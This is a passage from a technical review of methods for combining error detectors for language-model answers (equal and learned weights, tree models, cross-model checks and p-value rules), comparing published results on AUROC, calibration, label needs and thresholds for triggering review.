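| No | Accepts | 120 | 80 | 40% |
| No | Rejects | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Yes | Rejects | 30 | 70 | 70% |

Agreement signals a lower risk of error when the verifier accepts the answer but a higher risk when the verifier rejects it, perhaps because the model is repeating a false belief. A tree can handle this by splitting the answers by verdict first and by agreement second. No weighted sum can rank all four rows correctly, because disagreement would need a positive weight for accepted answers and a negative weight for rejected ones.

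How much this matters depends on the threshold. If reviewers can read 100 answers, the tree sends them the last row, which contains 70 errors. A sum with positive weights sends them the third row, where both detectors raise a warning, and finds 50 errors. If they can read 400, the sum and the tree select the same answers. An interaction that lowers a weighted sum's AUROC may therefore have no effect on a trigger with one fixed threshold.

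### Equal weights against learned weights

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) directly compared fixed weights with learned combiners in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*. They combined 19 detector scores for Llama-3-8B and the 16 that don't need hidden states for GPT-4o-mini. They used 100 labelled answers to put the scores on a common scale and to fit the combiners.

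Their measure is the prediction rejection ratio (PRR). It is computed by removing answers in order of error score, tracking the accuracy of those that remain, and scaling the result so that random removal scores 0 and perfect removal scores 1. Like AUROC, PRR measures how well the error scores rank answers, but PRR and AUROC values aren't comparable.

| Combiner | Trivia, Llama | Trivia, GPT | Mathematics, Llama | Mathematics, GPT |
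|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single detector | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Equal weights, raw scores | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Equal weights, standardised scores | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Weights equal to each detector's own PRR, standardised scores | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Linear model, standardised scores | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Linear model, calibrated scores | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
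| Single decision tree | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.43 |

Standardising the scores improved equal weighting in every column, by up to 0.18. Standardising requires typical answers but no labels. With standardised scores, equal weights matched or beat the best single detector on trivia but did worse than it on mathematics. This may be because the detectors differed more in quality on mathematics, and theory predicts that equal weights will fail when detectors differ in quality.

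The linear model had about five labelled answers per detector on Llama, well below Dawes's rough guide of 15 to 20. It still beat equal weights in three of the four columns, but equal weights led by 0.06 in the fourth, trivia with GPT-4o-mini.

The linear model's results depended on more than the 100 labels, however, because two of the detectors were also trained on labelled questions and answers. A designer with only 100 graded answers may get less from the linear model. The single decision tree did badly throughout, probably because one tree fitted to 100 answers depends heavily on which answers are in the sample.

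### Results from older models

The weighted average in the later study comes from Bouchard and Chauhan, who published it with uqlm, a Python toolkit. They tested it on six sets of 1,000 questions with GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, both long superseded. They tuned it on four fifths of the answers and tested it on the rest, repeating this until every answer had been tested.

When its weights were tuned for AUROC, the weighted average ranked first or second on AUROC for four of the six datasets with Gemini. Another variant tuned the weights and threshold together to maximise F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Bouchard and Chauhan treat correct answers as the positive class, so precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the system accepts.

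The weighted average had the highest F1 outright only on GSM8K, where it scored 0.62 against 0.58 for the best single consistency detector. On PopQA it scored 0.49 against 0.53, and on the other four sets the two tied or differed by 0.01. F1 can be high even without any error detection. About 70% of the answers on SVAMP were right, so accepting every answer would give an F1 of 0.82, compared with 0.88 for the weighted average and 0.89 for the best single detector. The comparison also somewhat favours the best single detector because it was chosen after the results were known.

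The study doesn't show which way of tuning is better, because it reports each version on a different measure. Tuning the weights and threshold jointly for F1 directly optimizes the decision to trigger an intervention. However, it gets less information from a small set of labels, because F1 changes only when an answer crosses the threshold, while AUROC compares every right answer with every wrong one.

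In *Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs*, Valentin, Fu and colleagues (2024) calibrated each detector's scores before combining them with logistic regression. They grouped answers by content, allowing the groups to overlap, and corrected the scores within each group so that stated error rates matched observed ones. They then converted each calibrated score p to log(p/(1−p)) and fitted the regression to these values. If the detectors were independent, Bayes' theorem would give each value a weight of 1. Fitting the weights lets the model reduce the influence of redundant detectors.

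The labelled sets were large, with about 14,000 TriviaQA answers available for fitting the combination. The combination classified 85.9% of the TriviaQA answers correctly, compared with 80.1% for the best single detector, which used ten extra samples. On the other three data sets, the gain was between 0.4 and 1.7 percentage points. On BIG-bench, a mixed collection of tasks, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 65.9% but F1 fell from 0.647 to 0.597. Accuracy and F1 both depend on one fixed cut-off here, so F1 may have fallen because of where the cut-off lay, not because the combination ranked answers less well.

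F1 is easy to misread here too. Three of the single detectors scored exactly 0.8157 on TriviaQA, the same score a system would get by accepting every answer when 68.9% are right, so they apparently flagged nothing at that cut-off.

Valentin and colleagues also searched for the best set of detectors within a limited number of model calls. On TriviaQA, a combination limited to five calls matched the accuracy of the best single detector with ten calls. They found no significant improvement from replacing logistic regression with random forests or gradient boosting.

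### The 2026 robustness study

Chauhan and colleagues tested four models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on nine data sets. Five contain short answers:

- BigMath and OpenR1-Math (mathematics)
- HotpotQA and SimpleQA (factual questions)
- DROP (reading comprehension)

One dataset combines two sets of programming problems. The last two datasets contain paragraphs about rivers and edible mushrooms. The system split each paragraph into about 32 claims and scored each one. This gives eight tests per model, or 32 in all.

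The short-answer tests used 19 detectors, including sampling consistency, token probabilities and two ways of asking the model about its own answer. The study randomly split each data set 25 times, using 70% for training and 30% for testing. A Gemini model graded the short answers, and its grades matched those of two human annotators on 99% and 96% of a sample of 400.

The headline result is that the best combination had a higher AUROC than the best single detector in 30 of the 32 tests. Chauhan and colleagues point out that they chose the single detector using the test data, which no designer can do. But they chose the best combination from four in the same way. The published AUROCs, rounded to two decimals, show how each combiner would have done if a designer had committed to it in advance:

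| Method | Average AUROC | Better than the best single detector | Equal | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single detector, chosen on the test data | 0.771 | | | |
| Weighted average | 0.784 | 24 | 6 | 2 |
| Logistic regression | 0.788 | 25 | 5 | 2 |
| Random forest | 0.794 | 24 | 5 | 3 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.781 | 19 | 6 | 7 |
| Best of the four, chosen on the test data | 0.797 | 29 | 2 | 1 |

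Rounding turns one of the 30 wins into a tie. The headline claim still holds in a weaker form. A designer who always used the weighted average would have beaten the best single detector in three quarters of the tests and lost to it in two. This is still a demanding comparison, because a designer who wanted to use the best single detector would have had to guess which of up to 19 it was.

The margins are small, though, and nine of the weighted average's 24 wins are by 0.01. Differences of that size can come from details of the runs. In one part of the study, the best black-box detector on HotpotQA with Gemini 2.5 Flash has an AUROC of 0.828, while the best of all the detectors, including the black-box ones, has 0.818. The best overall can't score lower than the best black-box detector on the same answers and splits, so the two figures must come from different ones. The published confidence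 intervals also reflect repeated divisions of the same questions, so they understate how much the results could change with new questions.

#### Logistic regression

Logistic regression equalled or beat the best single detector in 30 of the 32 tests. In a footnote to the uqlm study, however, Bouchard and Chauhan had reported that most of the individual scores they combined with logistic regression outperformed the combination, though they gave no figures or settings.

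A shortage of labels is an unlikely cause, since each training set had about 800 answers. With that many, logistic regression should give most of the weight to the best detector and perform nearly as well as that detector alone. The earlier fit may have used an unsuitable penalty, whereas the later study tried 18 settings and chose among them by AUROC. The two studies also used different models and detectors, and neither tested these explanations. The footnote gives no figures, and Valentin et al. and Bakman et al. also got good results from linear models, so the footnote is weak evidence against the method.

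#### Where the random forest did better

On OpenR1-Math, the weighted average stopped improving at 0.80 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.86 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the random forest reached 0.90 for both. For the two GPT models, the two methods differed by only 0.01.

The forest's lead over the weighted average can be partly explained without interactions. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, logistic regression also reached 0.90. It is a weighted sum too, but it finds its weights differently and allows negative ones.

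With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the probability the model gives to "True" when judging its own answer had an AUROC of 0.86 by itself. A weighted average could have matched this detector by giving it all the weight, yet the tuned average reached only 0.80. The search probably failed to find good weights, since 1,000 trials cover very little of the space of possible weights for 19 detectors. A better search might remove some of the forest's advantage. Logistic regression, which also uses a weighted sum, reached 0.85 on the same test, so the forest may still have learned a pattern that a weighted sum cannot represent.

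On the reading comprehension benchmark DROP with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weighted average and logistic regression both scored 0.69, no better than the best single detector, while the forest scored 0.74. On the two sets of factual questions, the forest did not beat the weighted average with any model. On code, the weighted average, logistic regression and the forest scored the same to two decimals with all four models.

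Results on long answers depended on the data set. On the mushroom claims, logistic regression and the weighted average did best with three of the models, and all four combiners tied on GPT-4o. On the river claims with GPT-4o, the forest scored 0.713 and the weighted average 0.677. The river set is about six times as large as the mushroom set, which may have helped the forest. Gradient boosting generally did poorly on long answers, and on the river claims from GPT-4o-mini its AUROC fell from 0.674 to 0.663 as the training set grew.

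#### Which detectors to combine

For the short-answer sets, Chauhan and colleagues also fitted combinations using only detectors that don't need token probabilities. They call these combinations "nearly as effective" as the full set because the combinations beat the best single detector of this kind in 19 of 20 tests.

That baseline is weaker than the one for the full set. Compared directly with the full-set combinations, the restricted ones had an AUROC about 0.03 lower on average, and 0.12 lower on OpenR1-Math with Gemini 2.5 Flash. On the same 20 tests, replacing the random forest with the weighted average lowered AUROC by only about 0.01. A designer with access to token probabilities will therefore usually gain more from adding them than from choosing a more flexible combiner. Token probabilities alone were not enough, since combinations of six scores from a single answer beat the best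 of the six in only 11 of 20 tests.

More detectors do not always help. On HotpotQA with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the restricted combination scored 0.857 and the full one 0.822. The study doesn't report the fitted weights, so readers can't tell whether self-reported confidence received a small weight.

#### CoCoA

CoCoA is one of several scores in the study that combine consistency with token probabilities without training. Among single scores, it was best in three tests, all with Gemini models. Chauhan and colleagues say it was never the top performer, which is true only if the comparison includes the trained combinations. The weighted average had a higher AUROC than CoCoA in 22 of the 24 tests that included both and tied in the other two, with an average gap of 0.06.

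CoCoA and the weighted average differ in their inputs as well as in training. CoCoA uses two pieces of information, while the weighted average uses up to 19, including CoCoA itself. The study doesn't include an equal-weight average of the same detectors, which would have shown how much the tuning added. It also doesn't test a hand-set sum such as BSDetector.

The formula also matters, so a poor result for one version of CoCoA is weak evidence about another. The version described here multiplies the answer's token confidence by its similarity to the samples, so one low factor is enough to lower the confidence. The version that Pawar and colleagues tested multiplies two uncertainties. With a token confidence of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.5, the first formula gives an error score of 1 − 0.45 = 0.55. The second gives 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 if each uncertainty is one minus the corresponding value.

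#### Calibration

Chauhan and colleagues also say that combinations are well calibrated, and the best of the four had an ECE of at most 0.06 in every test. But calibration varied by combiner, with an average ECE of 0.04 for both the random forest and logistic regression and 0.17 for the weighted average, which reached 0.42 on SimpleQA.

The search tuned the weighted average only to rank answers, so it couldn't be expected to do well on this measure. A designer could calibrate its output by fitting Platt scaling or isotonic regression on the same labels. Without that step, an output of 0.3 shouldn't be read as a 30% chance of error.

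### How many labels a combiner needs

In the robustness study, the weighted average settled after 100 to 200 labelled short answers. Logistic regression usually settled after 200 to 300, but it continued to improve up to 400 or 500 on some datasets, including OpenR1-Math. Random forests and gradient boosting needed 300 to 500.

As in the theory section, the number of answers of the rarer kind, correct or incorrect, matters more than the total number. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 94% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, so 100 of its answers contain about six errors and the full training set of 700 contains about 42. GPT-4o-mini answered only 8% of the SimpleQA questions correctly, so there the correct answers were rarer. The published curves also average over 25 random samples, while a designer has only one and may do worse than the curve suggests.

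For long answers, the sample size depends on whether paragraphs or claims are counted. A tenth of the mushroom set is only eight paragraphs, but it contains about 270 labelled claims. Claims from the same paragraph may share mistakes, so 270 claims probably provide less information than 270 separate answers.

Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, show that a learned combiner can also go wrong because of how the designer uses the labels. They used logistic regression to combine semantic entropy with the score from a probe that predicts whether the model's answer will be right. They did this for four small open models on three sets of questions. In seven of the 12 pairings of model and question set, the combination had a lower AUROC than semantic entropy alone.

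The largest loss was on medical questions with Ministral 8B, where semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.772, the probe 0.569 and the combination 0.628. The likely cause is that Phillips and colleagues trained the probe and the combiner on the same 700 answers. A probe fits its own training answers better than new ones, so the probe looked more reliable in the combiner's training data than it was, and the combiner gave it too much weight. They acknowledge this problem but call its effect mild.

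The usual remedy is to train the probe on four fifths of the answers, score the remaining fifth, and repeat until every answer has a score from a probe that wasn't trained on it. The combiner then learns from those scores. Equal weights would avoid the problem because they don't depend on the probe's performance on its training data. A small neural network, which can learn interactions, did no better overall than logistic regression.

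### Moving to other data

Chauhan and colleagues also trained combinations on one data set and tested them on a related one, for example training on OpenR1-Math and testing on BigMath. The best combination still beat the best single detector in 23 of 28 tests, tied in two and lost in three. Its AUROC was at most 0.03 lower than with training on the matching data set, and in 13 tests it was no lower.

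They again picked the best of the four combiners separately for each test, after seeing the results. They don't report each combiner's results, so a designer can't learn from the study whether simple weights lose less performance than a random forest when the data changes.

These results also cover only ranking. GPT-4o-mini answered 89% of HotpotQA questions correctly, but only 8% of SimpleQA questions. If the detectors' recall and false-positive rates stayed the same, a logistic regression trained on HotpotQA would rank SimpleQA answers just as well, but it would underestimate their log-odds of error by about 4.5. It would give an answer with a 50% chance of being wrong an estimated chance of about 1%, so a trigger set at 10% would not fire.

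Bakman and colleagues measured how far thresholds drift for single detectors. They chose thresholds on one data set to reach a target recall, applied them to TriviaQA, and averaged the gap between target and actual recall over all targets. For Llama-3-8B, the results included:

| Detector | Threshold set on TriviaQA | Set on other factual questions | Set on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 |
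| Average token log-probability | 0.030 | 0.093 | 0.103 |
| Probability of "True" | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.255 |
| Self-reported confidence | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.280 |

A threshold on self-reported confidence, set on GSM8K to catch 60% of errors, could easily have caught only about 30%, or nearly 90%, on other data. The detector missed its targets even when the data stayed the same, probably because the ratings take so few values that most recall levels cannot be achieved.

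Bakman and colleagues didn't repeat this test for combined scores. Averaging could cancel some of the drift if the detectors move in different directions, but a change that makes all of them more confident would also shift the combined score. The designer therefore needs to set a new threshold for new traffic, even if the weights stay the same.

### When AUROC and the trigger disagree

Phillips and colleagues argue that AUROC can miss failures that matter in deployment. They studied systems that withhold an answer when its error score is too high. On 150 labelled answers, they chose the threshold that kept the error rate among the released answers at or below a target. They then measured the error rate on 150 new answers and averaged its distance from the target across targets between 5% and 30%.

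Two of their cases show the disagreement in both directions:

| Case | Score | AUROC | Average distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, trivia | Semantic entropy | 0.844 | 0.045 |
| Qwen3 4B, trivia | Combination with probe | 0.910 | 0.077 |
| Ministral 8B, biomedical questions | Semantic entropy | 0.811 | 0.071 |
| Ministral 8B, biomedical questions | Combination with probe | 0.791 | 0.061 |

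With Qwen, the combination ranked answers better but missed its targets by more. With Ministral, it ranked them worse overall but came closer to its targets. It separated answers better among those that semantic entropy rated safest. A strict threshold has to lie within this group, which also contains the errors that the model repeats every time.

Phillips and colleagues conclude that adding the probe generally improves such a system. Their averages over several entropy detectors support this, but with semantic entropy, the combination came closer to the targets in only five of the 12 cases. With 150 answers to set the threshold and 150 to test it, many of the differences could also be due to chance. The results are stronger evidence for testing a trigger at its intended threshold than for using this combination.

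### Which combiner the evidence favours

| Situation | Combiner | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | Equal weights on standardised scores | Two data sets; good on trivia, worse than the best single detector on mathematics |
| 100 to 200 labelled short answers | Weighted average or logistic regression | Trees need more labels, and a single decision tree did very badly |
| 300 to 700 labels, mathematics or reading comprehension | Random forest, with logistic regression as a check | The forest led the weighted average by 0.00 to 0.10 in AUROC |
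| 300 to 700 labels, factual questions | Weighted average or logistic regression | The forest never beat the weighted average |
| Several hundred labels, code | Weighted average | Logistic regression and the forest scored the same |
| About 2,000 labelled claims from long answers | Weighted average or logistic regression | They led or tied on the mushroom claims |
| About 11,000 labelled claims from long answers | Random forest or logistic regression | The forest led the weighted average by up to 0.04 on the river claims |
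| Related data set, same kind of task | No clear favourite | Ranking held up, but there are no results for each combiner |
| New kind of task, or a different model | Unknown | No tests |

The last row covers common situations, such as a team that tunes its weights on mathematics and then applies them to factual questions, or one that replaces its model with a newer version. Chauhan and colleagues tested neither and warn that performance could fall much further than it did between related data sets. Their results give a reason to expect a drop when the model changes. On SimpleQA, the average token probability ranked answers well for GPT-4o, with an AUROC of 0.83, but barely better than guessing for Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.54. Weights tuned on GPT-4o would give that detector too much influence when applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

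## Studies of shared errors and of rules other than a weighted sum

Suppose the model in the treaty example gives the same wrong year, 1887, all six times, assigns it high probability and reports 99% confidence. The error scores might be 0 for sampling consistency, 0.02 for token probabilities and 0.01 for self-report. Any non-negative weights that add up to 1 give a weighted sum of at most 0.02. A threshold low enough to catch this answer would also flag every right answer with the same three scores. If 5% of the answers with these scores are wrong, each error caught comes with 19 false alarms on average. A learned combiner that receives only the same three scores can't separate the wrong answers from the right ones either, so the system needs evidence from another source.

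### How often detectors fail together

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked nine Qwen and Llama models science and trivia questions. They called an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the original wrong answer. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their mistakes. The largest models had about 70 billion parameters, so the trend may not extend to today's leading systems.

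They then tested detectors on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Averaged over the models and both sets of questions, the AUROCs were:

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probabilities | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Probability of "True" when the model judges its own answer | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Probe on the model's hidden states | 0.91 | 0.81 |

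Semantic entropy fails here almost by definition, since the study selected errors on which the samples agree. Token probabilities also performed close to chance, which is more informative because the selection did not force that result. The model's judgement of its own answer still helped somewhat, which supports including it as a guard against repeated errors. The probe did best, but its training examples included self-consistent errors from the same set of questions it was tested on. When it was trained on the other set, its AUROC fell to 0.75.

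A common cause could explain why several detectors miss the same errors. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) studied spurious correlations, which are associations in the training text that suggest an answer without making it true. In one case, a model was asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. It answered the Association for Computing Machinery, but the right answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. Among Wikipedia articles that mention either computer scientists or a given society, the share that mention both is about eight times as high for the wrong society as for the right one. Such an association can raise the wrong answer's token probability, the agreement among samples and the model's stated confidence together.

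Wang and colleagues controlled the strength of such associations by training small models on profiles of invented people and varying how often a surname determined a fact such as birthplace. The detectors had to separate answers about people in the training data from answers about people with new names. They did worse as surnames became more predictive, and most failed when the surname determined the fact 90% of the time.

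The study also tested four large models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, on SimpleQA questions. Stated confidence and agreement among ten answers were higher when the things named in the question and the answer often appeared together on Wikipedia. Part of that rise may be justified, since a strong association often points to the right answer. But on the two smaller open models, detectors based on token probabilities and hidden states also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones as the association grew stronger, and most detectors were barely better than guessing on the questions with the strongest associations.

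Wang and colleagues also prove a theorem about a simplified statistical model. A predictor that generalises well will be confident about unseen cases where a correlation is strong, so no confidence threshold can separate them from memorised cases. They count every confident answer about an unseen case as a hallucination, although 99% of such answers would be right under the theorem's assumptions. The theorem therefore shows that confidence can't distinguish memorised answers from inferred ones, which is a weaker claim than that it can't distinguish true answers from false ones.

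Few studies directly measure how strongly detectors' errors correlate. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, compared 46 scores on four benchmarks and three older open models. Some of the best scores produced strongly correlated rankings of the answers, even though they needed different amounts of computation. However, the study computed correlations over right and wrong answers together, while the formulas in the theory section need the correlation within each group. Agnimo and colleagues caution that their analysis does not establish whether combining scores would help.

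*Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) applied two uncertainty scores, CF and IG, to a Qwen model that answers questions about images. CF flagged 88.5% of the hallucinations, IG flagged 90.6%, and both flagged 86.6%. Both missed 7.6%, about seven times the 1.1% expected from independent detectors. The correlation between the two flags on these hallucinations, calculated from the reported rates, is about 0.69. By the formula for correlated judges, the pair is equivalent to about 1.2 independent detectors.

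### Comparing answers with a second model

In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) tested how much information a better formula could extract from repeated answers. They sampled ten answers per question and used a natural language inference model to rate, from 0 to 1, how strongly each answer implied each of the others, producing a 10 × 10 grid. Semantic entropy and several related methods reduce such a grid to one score.

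One study estimated the best score that any formula could produce by training a neural network on grids from answers labelled right or wrong, then testing it on new grids. With three models and two sets of questions, the best existing method always came close to the network's AUROC. Another network might score higher, so the true maximum may be above this estimate. The result still suggests that a designer who already has one good measure of sampling consistency will gain little by adding more formulas that use the same samples.

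Xue and colleagues then sampled ten answers from a second model and compared each with each of the first model's ten answers, which gave 100 ratings. The cross-model error score is one minus the average rating.

In one example, the question was who originally sang "Fool (If You Think It's Over)". Llama-3-70B named Elkie Brooks nine times and Chris Rea, the right answer, once. Mixtral, a weaker model overall, named Chris Rea all ten times. Counting matching pairs of answers gives a self-consistency error of 1 − 82/100 = 0.18 and a cross-model error of 0.90. The graded ratings gave similar values, 0.183 and 0.922. The low self-consistency error suggests that Llama's answer is fairly safe, but the high cross-model error is a strong sign that it may be wrong.

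A network trained on both grids had a clearly higher AUROC than one trained on the first model's answers alone. A plain weighted average of the two scores did almost as well as this learned combiner, provided that its weight suited the pair of models. The improvement therefore came from the evidence the second grid added.

Tan and colleagues also used a weighted average, but without sampling answers from the second model. They ran the first model's answer through the second model, trained a probe on the second model's hidden states, and averaged that probe's score with the score from the first model's own probe. On self-consistent errors, this raised the average AUROC from 0.81 to 0.86. In a test on answers from Qwen2.5-7B, they compared two small second models whose probes had almost the same AUROC alone (0.813). Adding the one from the Llama family raised the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.845,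 while adding the one from the Qwen family raised it only to 0.836. The gap is small and comes from a single set of questions, but it fits the theory that a detector adds more when it makes different mistakes.

Models can also share errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. The overlap could be larger between models of similar ability, since a model five times the size will answer some of those questions correctly. It could also be larger for errors caused by spurious correlations, because developers train on overlapping text. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in models from three developers, but did not report how often those models gave the same wrong answer.

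### Calling the second model only when needed

A large second model can multiply the computation. If the first model has 7 billion parameters and the second has 70 billion, comparing their answers adds about ten times the computation of sampling the first. Xue and colleagues therefore propose a staged check:

1. Compute the self-consistency error from the first model's samples.
2. Accept the answer if this error is below a lower threshold, and flag it if the error is above an upper threshold.
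3. For scores in between, sample the second model and flag the answer if the cross-model error reaches a third threshold.

The lower threshold determines whether this check can catch a repeated false answer. At 0.20, the system accepts the false answer "Elkie Brooks" without consulting Mixtral, while at 0.15 it consults Mixtral and can catch the error. When all ten samples agree, the error is close to 0, so catching a false answer would require the designer to send nearly every consistent answer to the second model. Otherwise, staging saves calls by skipping the second model on answers for which self-consistency gives no warning.

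With Llama-3-70B as the second model, the results averaged over the other models were:

| Questions | Largest gain in AUROC | Share of answers sent to the second model for 70% of the gain | For 95% of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (general knowledge) | 0.10 | 48.5% | 86.5% |
| TriviaQA | 0.10 | 43.0% | 78.5% |
| Natural Questions (Google searches) | 0.07 | 39.5% | 72.0% |

Keeping 95% of the gain thus saves 13.5% to 28% of the calls to the second model. The average total, including the first model's ten samples, falls from 20 calls per question to between 17 and 19. The saving is modest, perhaps because much of the gain comes from errors on which the first model's samples agree, although the study doesn't separate these errors from others. Keeping only 70% of the gain saves more than half of the second model's calls.

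When the second model was weaker than the first, using it on every question gave worse results than using it on only some. The last step does not use the self-consistency error, so a weak second model's score can override a strong first model's. A weighted average avoids this because it uses both scores.

The staged check needs labelled answers to set its thresholds. Xue and colleagues used 400 questions, and the thresholds worked nearly as well on different questions from the same data set. They also prove a bound on how far results on new questions can fall short, but it is too loose to be useful at this scale. With 200 wrong answers, 200 right ones and 20 candidate values for each of two thresholds, the bound allows the false-positive rate to be 17 percentage points from its target and the AUROC to fall by 0.35.

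### Combining p-values

Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2026), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, replace the weighted sum with a rule that limits false alarms. It requires a reference set of cases that the model handled well. For each detector, the system counts how many reference cases have an error score at least as high as the new one. With n reference cases, the p-value is

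q = (1 + number of reference scores at least as high) / (1 + n)

A p-value of 0.01 means that 1% of good cases would score at least this high, not that the answer has a 1% chance of being right.

Flagging an answer whenever any p-value is below 0.10 would cause too many false alarms. With three independent detectors, it would flag 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, of good answers. The rule instead sorts the K p-values from smallest to largest and flags the answer if, for any position j,

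q(j) ≤ α / [(1 + ε)·(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K)] × j/K

where α is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate. The sum of fractions protects against any kind of dependence between detectors, and ε is a safety margin for the limited size of the reference set.

Take three detectors, 999 reference cases, α = 0.10 and ε = 1. The sum of fractions is 1.83, so the three cut-offs are 0.0091, 0.0182 and 0.0273. These invented answers show how the rule behaves:

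| Consistency | Token probabilities | Self-report | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 0.016 | 0.400 | Flag, because the second-smallest value is below 0.0182 |
| 0.001 | 0.600 | 0.700 | Flag, because the smallest value is below 0.0091 |
| 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.030 | No flag, because even the largest cut-off is 0.0273 |
| 1.000 | 0.950 | 0.900 | No flag |

The third row shows a drawback of allowing for any dependence between detectors. The rule does not fire, even though only about three good answers in 100,000 would have all three p-values at or below 0.03 if the detectors were independent. A weighted sum can add up such mild warnings. The last row is the repeated false answer, which this rule also misses.

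Ratings with few distinct values do badly under this rule. If 5% of the good reference cases have the lowest confidence rating the model gives, the p-value for self-report never falls below 0.05. Self-report then can't contribute to any flag, but including it still tightens the cut-offs for the other detectors. A similar problem may explain why word overlap between samples, tested on TriviaQA with Mistral 7B, caught no hallucinations at a false-alarm rate of 10% despite an AUROC of 0.86.

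#### What the guarantee covers

If the reference set is large enough, the false-alarm rate stays at or below α with a chosen probability, 1 − δ, over random draws of the reference set. Under the published condition, with three detectors and about 1,000 reference cases, ε must be at least roughly 0.9 to guarantee a false-alarm rate at or below α = 0.10 for at least 90% of reference sets. The example's ε of 1 meets this condition.

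The guarantee doesn't cover recall, and it assumes that new good cases come from the same distribution as the reference cases. If users start asking harder questions, even good answers may get higher error scores, and the false-alarm rate can exceed α. Li and colleagues tried a reference set that mixed TriviaQA with CoQA, a set of conversational questions, and found almost no change in AUROC. But the mixture included questions from each data set they tested, so they didn't test the method on unfamiliar traffic.

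A weighted sum can have a similar guarantee. The designer fixes the weights, computes the sum for each reference case, and compares a new answer's sum with these to get one p-value. The trigger fires if that p-value is at most α. With 999 reference cases and α = 0.10, it fires when no more than 99 of them have a sum at least as high as the new one. This controls the false-alarm rate on average over reference sets, under the same assumption about traffic. It needs no correction for multiple p-values because there is only one.

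#### Results

Li and colleagues combined seven scores, all computed from 20 samples per question. These were some of the AUROCs:

| Method | Average over all tests | CoQA, Qwen3-4B | School mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single score | 0.875 | 0.819 | 0.756 |
| Average of the scores | 0.872 | 0.471 | 0.647 |
| Majority vote | 0.872 | 0.679 | 0.543 |
| Combined p-values | 0.894 | 0.761 | 0.622 |

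On CoQA with Qwen3-4B, two of the seven scores ranked answers the wrong way round, with AUROCs of 0.34 and 0.37. The plain average did worse than guessing, while the p-value rule's performance dropped much less. On mathematics, the average had a higher AUROC than the p-value rule, but at a false-alarm rate of 10% it caught 11% of hallucinations, compared with 18% for the p-value rule and 33% for the best single score.

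The p-value rule had only a small advantage over averaging where most scores worked. On HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark, it caught between 0.1 and 3.2 percentage points more hallucinations at a 10% false-alarm rate. The results also depended on how answers were graded. When they were graded by a language model instead of by word overlap, the best single score beat the combination in all eight tests on CoQA and TriviaQA. The study did not test tuned weights or a learned combiner, either of which could have reduced the influence of the two reversed scores.

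The high AUROCs also depend on an unusual definition of error. In most tests, a question counted as good only if at least 18 of the 20 sampled answers were right. A question with 15 right answers and five wrong ones therefore counted as a hallucination, so the detectors were partly predicting disagreement among samples. This favours consistency scores, and the figures aren't comparable with AUROCs for single answers.

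### Comparison with a weighted sum

| | Weighted sum | Staged cross-model check | Combined p-values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | None for equal weights, 100 or more for tuned weights; more to set the threshold | 400 questions in the study | Usually 1,000 good cases in the study, and no wrong ones |
| Calls per answer | Whatever its detectors need | 10 to the first model, plus 10 to the second for 72–87% of answers to keep 95% of the gain | Whatever its detectors need; 20 in the study |
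| False alarms | Estimated from labels, or limited by turning the sum into a p-value | Estimated from labels | Limited to α if new good cases resemble the reference set |
| Explanation for a flag | How much each detector contributed | The samples disagreed, or the second model gave a different answer | Which scores are rare among good answers |

Collecting only good cases still requires grading the bad ones. On TriviaQA, Llama-2-13B's answers to 73% of the questions counted as hallucinations, so finding 1,000 good cases would require grading answers to about 3,600 questions.

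A staged check can give a reviewer the most useful explanation, because it shows a second model's answer, which may be right. For a p-value flag, the reviewer might read that only eight of 999 good answers had samples that disagreed this much. That is easier to interpret than a contribution of 0.16 to a weighted sum, but it doesn't indicate what the right answer is.

### When one detector is certain and the others are silent

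The treaty example weights sampling consistency at 0.5, token probabilities at 0.3 and self-report at 0.2, and its trigger fires when the weighted sum exceeds 0.30. If one detector gives an error score of 1 and the other two give 0, the trigger fires only if the high score comes from sampling consistency, which makes the sum 0.50. A score of 1 from token probabilities gives exactly 0.30, which doesn't exceed the threshold, and the same score from self-report gives 0.20.

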